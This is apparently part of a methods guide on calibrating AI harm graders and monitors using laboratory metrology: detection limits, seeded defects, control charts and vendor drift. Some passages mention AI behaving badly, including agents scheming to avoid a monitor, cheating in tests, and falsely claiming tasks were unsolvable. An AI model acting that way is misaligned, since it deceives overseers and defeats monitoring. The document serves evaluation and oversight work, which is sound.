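The chemist would miss half of the samples whose true amount equals the critical level, so the detection limit has to be higher. If the average blank reading is well known, the critical level is 1.64 standard deviations of the blank above that average, and the detection limit is 3.29 standard deviations above it. Medical laboratories use nearly the same scheme under CLSI guideline EP17, *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures*. *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation* (Armbruster and Pry, 2008) defines their "limit of blank" as the mean of the blank readings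 plus 1.645 standard deviations.

For the grader, the blank is a set of 100,000 transcripts with no severe failures, and its reading is the number of flags.

1. The blank averages 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000 flags, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 69.
2. The critical level is 1.645 × 69, or 113 flags above the average. A total above 5,113 is evidence of real failures.
3. The detection limit is 3.29 × 69, or 227 flags above the average.
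4. Each real failure adds 0.85 flags on average, which is the grader's Youden's index. The limit is therefore 227 / 0.85, or 267 failures in 100,000, which is 0.27%.

Ten failures would add only 8.5 flags to a total that varies by 69 from chance alone.

This calculation assumes that the laboratory knows the false-flag rate exactly. If it estimated the 5% from 300 harmless items, the standard uncertainty of that estimate is 1.26 percentage points, as in the uncertainty budget, compared with 0.07 points for the flag rate itself. Combining the two as variances still gives 1.26 points, so the lowest failure rate the grader can detect is 3.29 × 1.26 / 0.85 = 4.9%, almost 500 times the rate the laboratory is looking for.

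| How the laboratory knows the false-flag rate | Critical level, as a true rate | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| From 100,000 harmless transcripts | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| From 10,000 harmless transcripts | 0.44% | 0.89% |
| From 300 harmless transcripts | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The second row corresponds to Currie's "paired observations", in which the chemist measures the blank only as precisely as the sample. Labelling 100,000 transcripts by hand would defeat the purpose of having a grader, and even then the limit would be 38 times too high.

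The blanks should also vary as much as the real measurements do. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* reports 120 readings of blank sputum, taken over three days with two batches of reagent and two analysers. A grader's blanks should similarly cover several days, prompt wordings and kinds of harmless transcript. Otherwise the standard deviation and the limit calculated from it will be too low.

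### Having people read every flag

The usual remedy is a second stage, in which people read all 5,000 or so flagged transcripts and keep only the real failures. If they never mistake a harmless transcript for a failure, the blank reads exactly zero, and a single confirmed failure is enough to show that the model can fail this way. NIST gives the detection limit for this case as 3.00 counts, because a process that produces three counts on average produces none only 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The limit for the true rate is therefore

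3 / (number of transcripts × sensitivity) = 3 / (100,000 × 0.90)

or 1 in 30,000. That is about 80 times better than the best figure in the table, and it no longer depends on the 300 harmless items.

The false-flag rate now determines how much people have to read. At ten minutes per flag, one reader would need more than 800 hours. Real transcripts may take much longer. Those from tests of AI agents can each run to dozens of pages, according to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using automated evaluations as a screening tool alongside "periodic human review". Periodic review is not enough here, because the formula works only if people read every flag.

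Some changes to the design make the reading go further:

| Design | Flags that people read | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, false-flag rate known exactly | None | 1 in 375 |
| People read every flag | About 5,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| A second grader filters the flags first | About 260 | 1 in 27,000 |
| A stricter grader reads 500,000 transcripts | About 5,000 | 1 in 117,000 |

The third row assumes that the second grader has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, which is optimistic for two AI models. If both wrongly flag the same harmless transcripts, people will have more to read. In the last row, the grader catches only 70% of failures but wrongly flags just 1% of harmless transcripts. For a fixed amount of human reading, the ratio of sensitivity to the false-flag rate matters more than sensitivity alone, provided that extra transcripts are easy to get.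 This holds only if the stricter grader catches 70% of the severe failures, not just 70% of the obvious ones.

The formula also assumes that the checkers make no mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed one harmless transcript in 1,000, they would confirm about five false flags, and the blank would no longer be zero. The laboratory would then need at least ten confirmations to claim a detection, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 8,400. It can fix this with little extra work by giving the few confirmed transcripts to a second panel.

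Wrong dismissals are harder to fix, because nobody looks at a dismissed transcript again. If the checkers dismissed half of the real failures, the limit would double to 1 in 15,000. They may become careless, because they may read hundreds of false flags before reaching a real one. Like the grader, they might also be fooled by a confident response that disguises what it provides. The laboratory can test them by secretly adding known failures to the flagged transcripts.

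### Sensitivity to severe failures

The 90% is the least reliable figure in the formula because the laboratory measured it on 200 ordinary harmful responses, and the severe failures may look quite different.

To claim at least 95% sensitivity with 95% confidence, a laboratory must test the grader on 59 severe failures, and the grader must catch them all. If its true sensitivity were 95%, it would do so with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the grader misses one, it needs to catch 92 out of 93. Claiming at least 90% sensitivity with the same confidence requires catching 29 out of 29.

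Few laboratories have 59 natural examples of a failure. If one transcript in 10,000 contains the failure, people would have to read about 590,000 transcripts to collect that many. Suppose a laboratory has five examples from past incidents and the grader catches all five. The grader's true sensitivity could still be as low as 55%, because a grader with that sensitivity would catch all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With a sensitivity of 55% instead of 90%, the detection limit is 1 in 18,000.

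The five examples are also a biased sample. Somebody noticed them, perhaps with the help of a similar grader, so failures that are hard to notice are missing from the set. Artificial examples can enlarge the set, but their writers can include only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

### Evidence from scanning transcripts

In April 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the US centre CAISI (as it was then called), METR and other organisations published the guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). It uses "scanner" to mean any automated method of finding patterns in transcripts, including AI graders. CAISI had already used such tools to find cheating in its own tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

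The guide's worked example is a scanner that looks for refusals in cybersecurity tasks. A keyword search missed refusals with unexpected wording, so the researchers switched to an AI grader. On 400 samples labelled by a researcher, it reached an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the model refused. Reviewing the results, they found that some models had abandoned tasks while claiming that the tasks were unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the validation set again. The almost perfect score had not revealed this gap in the definition. The second run was also a weaker test than the first, because the researchers had already used that set to improve the rubric.

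Unlike refusals, severe failures are too rare to label by hand in useful numbers. Dubois and colleagues report that AI graders do better with explicit signs of cheating than with subtle ones. They list as open questions how well graders handle long transcripts and how large a validation set should be. For rare behaviours, they suggest scanning more data, or running a broader scanner first and having people sort what it finds.

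They also advise evaluators to review a sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag. This is a good check on common failures, but it can do little to rule out rare ones, and the laboratory is worried about even a single failure. If people read 300 of the 95,000 unflagged transcripts and find no failures, the true failure rate among the unflagged transcripts could still be 3 / 300, or 1%, which would mean 950 missed failures.

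OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows how much the meaning of a zero count depends on the monitor's sensitivity. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI scanned tens of millions of internal sessions over five months. None triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and staff reviewed them. If the monitor catches 90% of scheming, zero cases in ten million sessions would put the rate below about 1 in 3 million. If it catches 1%, the limit would be only about 1 in 33,000. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is evidence of sensitivity only to problems people noticed, and a scheming model would try not to be noticed.

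### Making rare failures more common

An evaluator who can't find a failure in ordinary transcripts can ask the same question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

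An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B shows that the judge's false-flag rate was lower than that on this model's answers. For the other models, people would have to read a sample of the flagged answers to estimate how many were actually harmful.

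Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Averaged over all samples, these weights estimate how often the original model gives harmful answers. The estimates matched those from repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000.

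*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the method's estimate can collapse if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce. This is hard to check from within the method. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using an unsafe version by sampling only from the original model and devoting more computation to half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Both approaches use the model's internal activations, which developers rarely give outside laboratories.

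### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from requests that almost cause a failure. For each request, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They fit a line to the ten highest values in a small test set, using a suitable scale, and extend it to a larger number of requests.

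The scale is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁵, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor for every further tenfold increase:

| Requests | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.001% |
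| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 8.3% |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests and saw no failure would thus learn that a deployment of 100,000 requests probably contains one that produces the failure about once in 12 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which implies that the remaining forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

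Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a case where it fails consistently. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, they used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They trace such errors to the assumptions that scores continue along the same line far beyond the test set and that the test set already contains the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million uses a trick that nobody has tried, scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about it.

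Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. In their two main experiments, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A developer can do this but an outside laboratory cannot, and the laboratory would also have to check that the improvement holds on requests unlike those in the training set.

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided using an AI grader by calculating the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword directly. If the laboratory used its own grader to estimate elicitation probabilities, a 5% false-flag rate would hide a true probability of 0.1%, so people would have to read the flagged transcripts here too. Extrapolation is a reasonable way to decide where to look next, but it shouldn't replace a limit based on graded transcripts.

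### How to report that nothing was found

"No severe failures found" is meaningless without the detection limit. After the laboratory's checkers have read every flag and confirmed none, it could write:

"We found no confirmed case in 100,000 transcripts, after reviewers read all 5,012 that the grader flagged. If the grader flags 90% of real cases and the reviewers recognise every one it flags, the true rate is below 1 in 30,000 with 95% confidence. The grader caught all five known severe cases, but with so few cases its sensitivity could still be as low as 55%, which would raise the limit to 1 in 18,000."

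The second limit combines two 95% bounds, so its confidence level is at least 90%. The laboratory should also report where the transcripts came from, because the limit applies only to similar requests, and attackers who adapt to the model will send different ones.

Repeated answers to the same request count for less here too. If the 100,000 transcripts came from only 1,000 requests, and the failure occurs almost every time for some requests and never for the rest, the limit is about 1 in 300.

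A reader also needs to compare the limit with the number of requests the model will receive. A rate just below 1 in 30,000 would allow about 33,000 severe failures in a billion requests. If the developer needs assurance that the rate is below 1 in a million, the laboratory would have to grade about 3.3 million transcripts without finding a severe failure, and its checkers would have to read about 170,000 flagged transcripts.

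## Checking the grader in use with known answers and seeded defects

The laboratory measured its grader's error rates once, before putting the grader into use. A change to the parser, a new style of transcript or an update to the grader model could suddenly alter those rates, and the laboratory couldn't tell from the flag count. Chemists' instruments can drift too, so chemists run samples with known contents alongside the real ones every day.

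Here is how a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water does this, with the nearest equivalents for the harm grader:

| Item | What the chemist runs | Equivalent for the harm grader |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Lead-free water | A harmless transcript |
| Positive control | Water with a known amount of lead | A transcript that the panel labelled harmful |
| Spiked sample | A customer's water plus a known amount of lead | A real, harmless transcript with a harmful step inserted |
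| Blind control | Any of these, disguised as a customer's sample | Any of these, hidden among ordinary transcripts |

The spiked sample can reveal problems that the positive control misses. Suppose a customer's water reads 2.0 micrograms of lead per litre, and the chemist adds 10.0 more. If the reading rises only to 9.5, she has recovered 75% of what she added, so something in that water is suppressing the signal. The positive control, made by adding lead to clean water, would have read correctly. The blind control guards against staff who take extra care with samples they know to be tests. ISO/IEC 17025 lists both control charts and blind samples among the ways a laboratory can monitor its results.

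Encryption software is checked in a similar way. NIST's validation programme uses known-answer tests, in which the software encrypts a fixed message with a fixed key and must produce exactly the right output. The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, also requires products to run such tests on themselves after deployment and stop encrypting if one fails. An AI grader can't be expected to get every answer right, so its limits have to allow for some errors.

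Airport screening is a closer parallel, because real bombs are rare, like the severe failures in the laboratory's 100,000 transcripts. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the officer responds, a message reveals that the object was artificial, and the system records a hit or a miss. Without these images, an airport would have almost no data on how often its officers catch bombs.

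In mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978, programmers check their tests by making a small deliberate change to a program, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to". If every test still passes, the tests have a gap. The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) also recreated failures to check tests, explaining, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Several backup monitors in that project had confirmed that intermediate events occurred but not that a usable backup existed.

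### Putting control items into the stream

Suppose the laboratory now grades 4,000 transcripts a day and can afford 200 control items on top. It could proceed as follows.

1. It makes half of the items harmful and half harmless. Some harmless ones discuss dangerous subjects without helping anyone, because plain refusals are too easy.
2. It makes most of the harmful items by inserting one defect into a real transcript that the panel found harmless, and keeps the original as a twin.
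3. It grades the defects by severity under written rules, for instance from one correct but vague step up to a complete procedure.
4. A second expert checks that each defect does what its writer intended.
5. It gives the items ordinary file names and formatting, shuffles them into the day's work, and sends each to the grader in a separate call.
6. It fixes the limits, and what happens when a day's score breaches them, before the first run.

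Realistic defects are easier to write from records of past mistakes. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which tests a grader on reports by security analysts, bases its planted defects partly on review comments from real security operations centres.

The written severity rules matter too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted errors in clinical notes. When two frontier models rated the importance of the same details without a rubric, they agreed at a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, although that test used a different pair of models and different details.

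The second expert in step 4 should expect to find problems. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by a panel of models. Often the fact survived elsewhere in the note, or the note no longer read naturally. Without that check, many of the failed attempts would have been counted as the grader's errors.

### A control chart for the daily score

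A control chart plots each day's score against limits set by its normal scatter. Walter Shewhart introduced the method at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s, and the usual limits lie three standard deviations either side of the expected value. For a share p of n items, the lower limit is

p − 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the grader normally gets 95% of the 200 items right, the standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or 1.54 points, and the lower limit is about 90.4%. The laboratory expects ten wrong verdicts a day, and 20 or more breach the limit.

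| Grader's true accuracy on control items | Chance of a breach each day | Average wait for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (no change) | 0.3% | About a year |
| 93% | 7% | About two weeks |
| 90% | Just over 50% | About two days |

The daily chart is slow to catch a small decline, so the laboratory should also plot weekly totals. With 1,400 items a week, the limit rises to about 93.3%, and a grader whose accuracy has fallen to 93% will fall below it in roughly two weeks out of three.

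Like raw agreement, a single chart can hide a useless grader. If only 15 of the 200 items were harmful, a grader that never flagged anything would score 92.5% and stay within the limits. The laboratory therefore needs separate charts for harmful and harmless items. With 100 of each and an expected accuracy of 95% on both, each chart's lower limit is about 88.5%.

The formula assumes a fresh draw of items each day. If the laboratory repeats the same 200, the scatter is usually smaller, by an amount that depends on the grader, and the limits are too wide. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) reports a test on research claims with seeded faults in which an AI grader gave the same verdict in all five runs on 396 of 504 items, but a version with access to a calculator did so on only 259. The laboratory can measure its own grader's scatter over the first month and set the limits from that.

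When a score crosses a limit, staff hold the day's results and look for ordinary causes first, such as unreadable replies or the wrong prompt. If they find a real change in the grader, they have to recalibrate it and regrade everything graded since the last good check. They must not keep retesting with new items until the grader passes, because a grader whose accuracy has dropped to 90% would pass at least one of three attempts about 85% of the time.

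Deciding the consequences in advance removes some of the temptation. Chang and colleagues scored 100 control rationales along with their 1,000 ordinary ones, and decided beforehand what they would publish at each level of agreement between the graders. They would report a ranking if the average weighted kappa was at least 0.4, only a finding about method if it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and no ranking if it was below 0.2.

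### Estimating how many defects remain

Seeded defects can also be used to estimate how many real ones a review missed. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software in the early 1970s. Suppose the laboratory plants 100 defects in a large batch of transcripts. The grader finds 80 of them, along with 40 native defects (ones that were already there), which people confirm. If native defects are as easy to find as seeded ones, the 40 are 80% of the total:

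total native defects = 40 / 0.80 = 50

So ten remain. But if native defects are only half as easy to find as seeded ones, the grader caught 40% of them. The total is then 40 / 0.40, or 100, and 60 remain.

Both calculations use the same counts, which give no reason to prefer either. Chance variation in the 80 is a much smaller problem, since a 95% interval for the share of seeded defects found gives about 5 to 16 remaining defects. Planting 1,000 defects instead of 100 would narrow that range but would not test the assumption about native defects.

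The factor of one half is realistic. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated customer-service agent. A grader told to check every step caught 44 of 50 runs (88%) in which the inserted fault made the agent stop too early. When a language model drove the agent, a rule-based checker found 13 runs with faults, all of them early stops, and the grader caught 6 of them (46%). The runs it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, whereas the runs with inserted early stops ended with a holding message.

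Thirteen cases are too few to measure the difference precisely. If the laboratory used 46% as its grader's catch rate for native defects, the 40 defects it found would imply that 47 remained. But based on the 95% interval for 6 out of 13, the number remaining could be anywhere from 13 to about 170.

Scientific papers show a similar gap. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers on artificial intelligence. Their review system caught more than 70% of those that contradicted a main claim, but at most 26% of the errors in a set of withdrawn papers. The three rival systems also did worse on the withdrawn papers. The difference in subject may explain some of the gap, because the withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics. But people who read 50 of the planted contradictions judged that 34% did not fit the neighbouring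 sentences, and genuine mistakes rarely stand out this way.

The evidence from conventional software is more encouraging. René Just and colleagues reported in 2014 that about three-quarters of 357 real bugs were closely tied to at least one standard mutation. The other quarter were not, and nobody has an equivalent catalogue of the ways an AI model gives harmful help. The laboratory should state that a seeded catch rate applies only to seeded defects, and use Mills's estimate mainly to decide whether a batch needs another reading.

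### What seeded tests have found

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library, built by RAND researchers, that makes control items by having a language model rewrite graded examples. Some rewrites reverse the correct verdict, while others change only the layout, wording or length. A second model checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. For agent transcripts, one model plans the edits and another makes them message by message, so that later messages stay consistent with earlier ones.

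Dev and colleagues planted violations in 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, and made 16 more that met the rubric.

| Grader | Caught the planted violation | Accepted the compliant transcript |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

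With 16 items, even 14 catches are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 62% to 98%, so the table can't be used to rank the graders. It does show that the items take a lot of work to prepare. People had to edit 14 of the 16 planted violations, largely because the safety training of the model that wrote them interfered.

The four graders averaged 63% accuracy on ten HarmBench responses rewritten to reverse the correct verdict. They averaged only 68% on unaltered duplicates, so most of the errors did not come from the reversal. A seeded test therefore needs the untouched originals for comparison.

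Mohammadi uses this comparison as his main measure, subtracting the share of clean originals that a grader flags from the share of faulty copies it flags. One of his graders saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault that never changed the reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, and it flagged the clean originals exactly as often. A smaller model flagged 397 of 400 runs, so its catch rate was 99% but its verdicts were useless for telling faulty runs from clean ones.

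The larger model did far better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. But it mostly missed the promises that Mohammadi had added to the agent's reply. It caught one of the four added sentences all eight times, and the other three only once in 42 tries altogether. An evaluator who had written only the sentence it always caught would have reported a perfect score, so each kind of defect needs several wordings.

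Detection also varies between kinds of defect. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in records of AI agents working with patient files. Given the full record, six graders caught an average of 99% of swapped units but only 49% of cases where the agent misreported a clinical value. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the grader noted the contradiction in its explanation but still passed the run, which a clearer rubric might fix. MedGemma, the one medically trained grader, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. Only 12 of the planted faults were of the highest severity, so an evaluator who cares most about the worst cases has to plant more of them.

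Graders have particular trouble noticing missing information. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best of 11 AI systems found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure. Fox and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked graders to compare flawed clinical notes with unflawed versions of the same notes. Graders scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

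The grader did better when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the better of two versions caught only 37% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged about 6% of clean ones.

A grader of safety documents needs to notice missing evidence, because the flaw may be a test that nobody ran. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) studies AI review of assurance cases, which include safety cases, and mentions an air traffic control case with more than 500 pages and nearly 400 supporting documents. The study rated the AI's reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a review could do well on all three and still miss a gap in the argument. Deleting one piece of evidence from a sound case would directly test whether the AI notices such gaps.

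Tests of AI reviewers on scientific papers suggest how well graders will catch errors in long documents. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors of varying severity. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. It had noted some of the missed errors in its log but left them out of the final review.

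### Keeping the control set secret and fresh

Control items have to stay private, like the reference set. Litvak published his papers and errors, and accepts that they can no longer serve as a test. Public benchmarks carry the same risk, and Usami and colleagues could not rule out that their graders had been trained on RewardBench 2. Private items can leak too, because every call to a hosted grader sends the item to the company that runs the grader. The laboratory should check whether that company keeps such data or trains on it.

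A day with no errors also warrants suspicion, because a perfect score is above the 200-item chart's upper limit of 99.6%. The grader may have improved, but it may also have seen the items before.

A grader might also recognise a control item it has never seen, for instance because the inserted step is more polished than the text around it. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS*, a set of 713 planted errors in scientific papers, and list avoiding such giveaways among the main difficulties. The laboratory can check for them by mixing 50 control items with 50 ordinary transcripts and asking another model to pick out the controls. Guessing would classify about 50 of the 100 correctly, and a score of 60 or more would be a reason to rewrite the items. A lower score is only weak reassurance, since the grader may notice something the other model doesn't.

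Items also become outdated, because a grader's errors can differ between versions of an agent, as Li found. The laboratory could keep a pool of 1,000 items, draw 200 a day at random, and replace the oldest 100 each week with items built from recent transcripts. Each item would then run about 14 times during its ten weeks in the pool. As with WHO's replacement standards, the old and new items should overlap for a few days, because otherwise the laboratory could not tell a harder batch from a worse grader.

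## Keeping control of a grader that someone else owns and updates

A control chart can show a laboratory that its grader has changed, but the laboratory may have no way to change it back. The technician owns her balance and can keep it for 20 years, but many AI graders are commercial models that run on the supplier's servers. The supplier holds the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the laboratory can't inspect the grader, freeze it or keep a copy.

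The laboratory can't be sure which model it is using when a supplier hosts the grader. Usami and colleagues recorded a hash for some of the graders they ran from installed files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anything in the file does. For hosted models they had only the name the supplier gave, which they treat as a declaration, not proof of identity.

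### What changes without notice

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first token of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers counted only large jumps from one day's average to the next. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When they asked four of the providers about earlier cases, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

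The test can't identify what changed, but other cases show what can change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs in its serving system that intermittently degraded its Claude models between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice. Fortune (2026) reported more complaints the following April, about the programming tool Claude Code, and another postmortem.

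**Numerical precision** can change because a provider can save money by storing the weights with fewer digits (quantisation). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some might quietly switch to a cheaper version, but they have no confirmed case.

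Safety filters affect a harm grader more than most other uses of a model, because the grader reads the kind of text the filters are meant to block. If the supplier tightens its filter, the grader might refuse the worst transcripts first. The laboratory should therefore chart refusals and unreadable replies separately.

A supplier can also retire a version. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 models as essay graders. Partway through, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as "legacy" and its endpoint stopped accepting requests, so the study has its grades for the Portuguese essays but not the English ones.

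Finally, a reseller may serve **a different model** under the advertised name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the options as a smaller model from the same family, a quantised or fine-tuned copy, or another company's model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One endpoint answered requests for GPT-4o-mini with responses resembling those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4% on competition mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3%, but on difficult science questions they score 44.6% and 42.9%. A customer who checked only science would probably not have noticed the substitution.

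### What a new version does to the grades

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian school essays, which the models graded from 0 to 1,000.

| Replacement | Change in average grade |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

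A school that followed the Sonnet upgrades would have seen the same essays gain 45 points and then lose 133. Correlation with human grades would have helped little in spotting such differences, because it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models, even though their average severity differed by up to 219 points.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which a new version can differ, each with its own remedy.

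- The whole scale moves but the ranking survives. The evaluator recalibrates.
- Items change places in the ranking. No conversion formula can restore the old order, so the evaluator regrades the items or keeps the old version.
- The grader stops telling items apart. The evaluator must not use it.

Mistral Small 3.2 showed the third kind of failure when it graded research proposals. It gave 93% of them the same score but wrote a specific justification for each. The same version could still distinguish good work from bad on code review, so a successful check on one task is weak evidence that a grader will work on another.

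Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 calls on known items before switching grader versions. When they tried this on the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the check correctly showed that the scale had moved. But the new version was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the 48 known items and 0.73 stricter on a larger set of proposals, so a small check can identify the kind of change and still underestimate its size.

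### Rules for instruments that can change

Several clauses of ISO/IEC 17025 bear on a hosted grader. Clause 6.4 requires a laboratory to verify equipment before using it, take practicable steps to prevent unintended adjustments, and record the software version. Clause 6.6 makes the laboratory responsible for the services it buys, so it must set criteria for suppliers, monitor them and tell them what it requires. Clause 7.11 requires the laboratory to authorise, document and validate changes to its data-management software before they take effect. If an outside company runs that software, the laboratory must ensure that the company also meets the standard's requirements.

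A grader is arguably equipment, software and a bought service. When a supplier updates a model overnight, the laboratory can't validate the change beforehand. The laboratory can ask for a dated version and a notice period in the contract, and hold each day's results until the grader passes a check.

Legal metrology, which regulates instruments used in trade, is stricter because an instrument's owner can profit from its errors, as when a petrol pump overstates the volume. OIML's guidance on instrument software requires the part of the software that affects the measurement to be protected against tampering and to carry an identifier that the instrument can display. When the software is updated, either an authorised person verifies the instrument again before anyone uses it, or the instrument itself checks that the new software is genuine and intact and logs the update in a record that inspectors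 can read.

Makers of AI medical devices want to improve them after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows for this through predetermined change control plans, and it finalised guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

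Both schemes place duties on the maker of the instrument, but a company that sells a general-purpose model has no such duty to a testing laboratory. OIML's approach also depends on access to the software, which the laboratory lacks. The FDA's approach is easier to borrow, because the laboratory can write its own plan listing the changes it expects, the test each must pass, and the action to take if one fails.

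### A routine for the laboratory

1. **Record the configuration.** The laboratory saves the requested model name, the name returned with each reply, the provider, date and settings, the full prompt, and the exact version of the parser code. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a template of 45 questions on five cards. They ask for the model's version and date of access, whether an open alternative exists, and what the plans are for maintaining or retiring the grader. A completed card still contains only the name that the supplier declared, so the laboratory needs its own evidence that the model stayed the same.
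2. **Archive the transcripts.** With the transcripts and the grader's complete replies, the laboratory can regrade old material when a version disappears.
3. **Run a fixed check set every day.** These are labelled items that never change, kept alongside the rotating control items. Borderline cases are the most useful, because the grader's verdict on a blatant one rarely flips.
4. **Fix the triggers for recalibration in advance.**
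5. **Run the old and new versions side by side** before switching.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) explains why the check items must stay fixed. When the flag rate falls, either the assessed model has improved or the grader has changed. The assessed model can't affect old, labelled items, so a shift in the verdicts on those items points to the grader.

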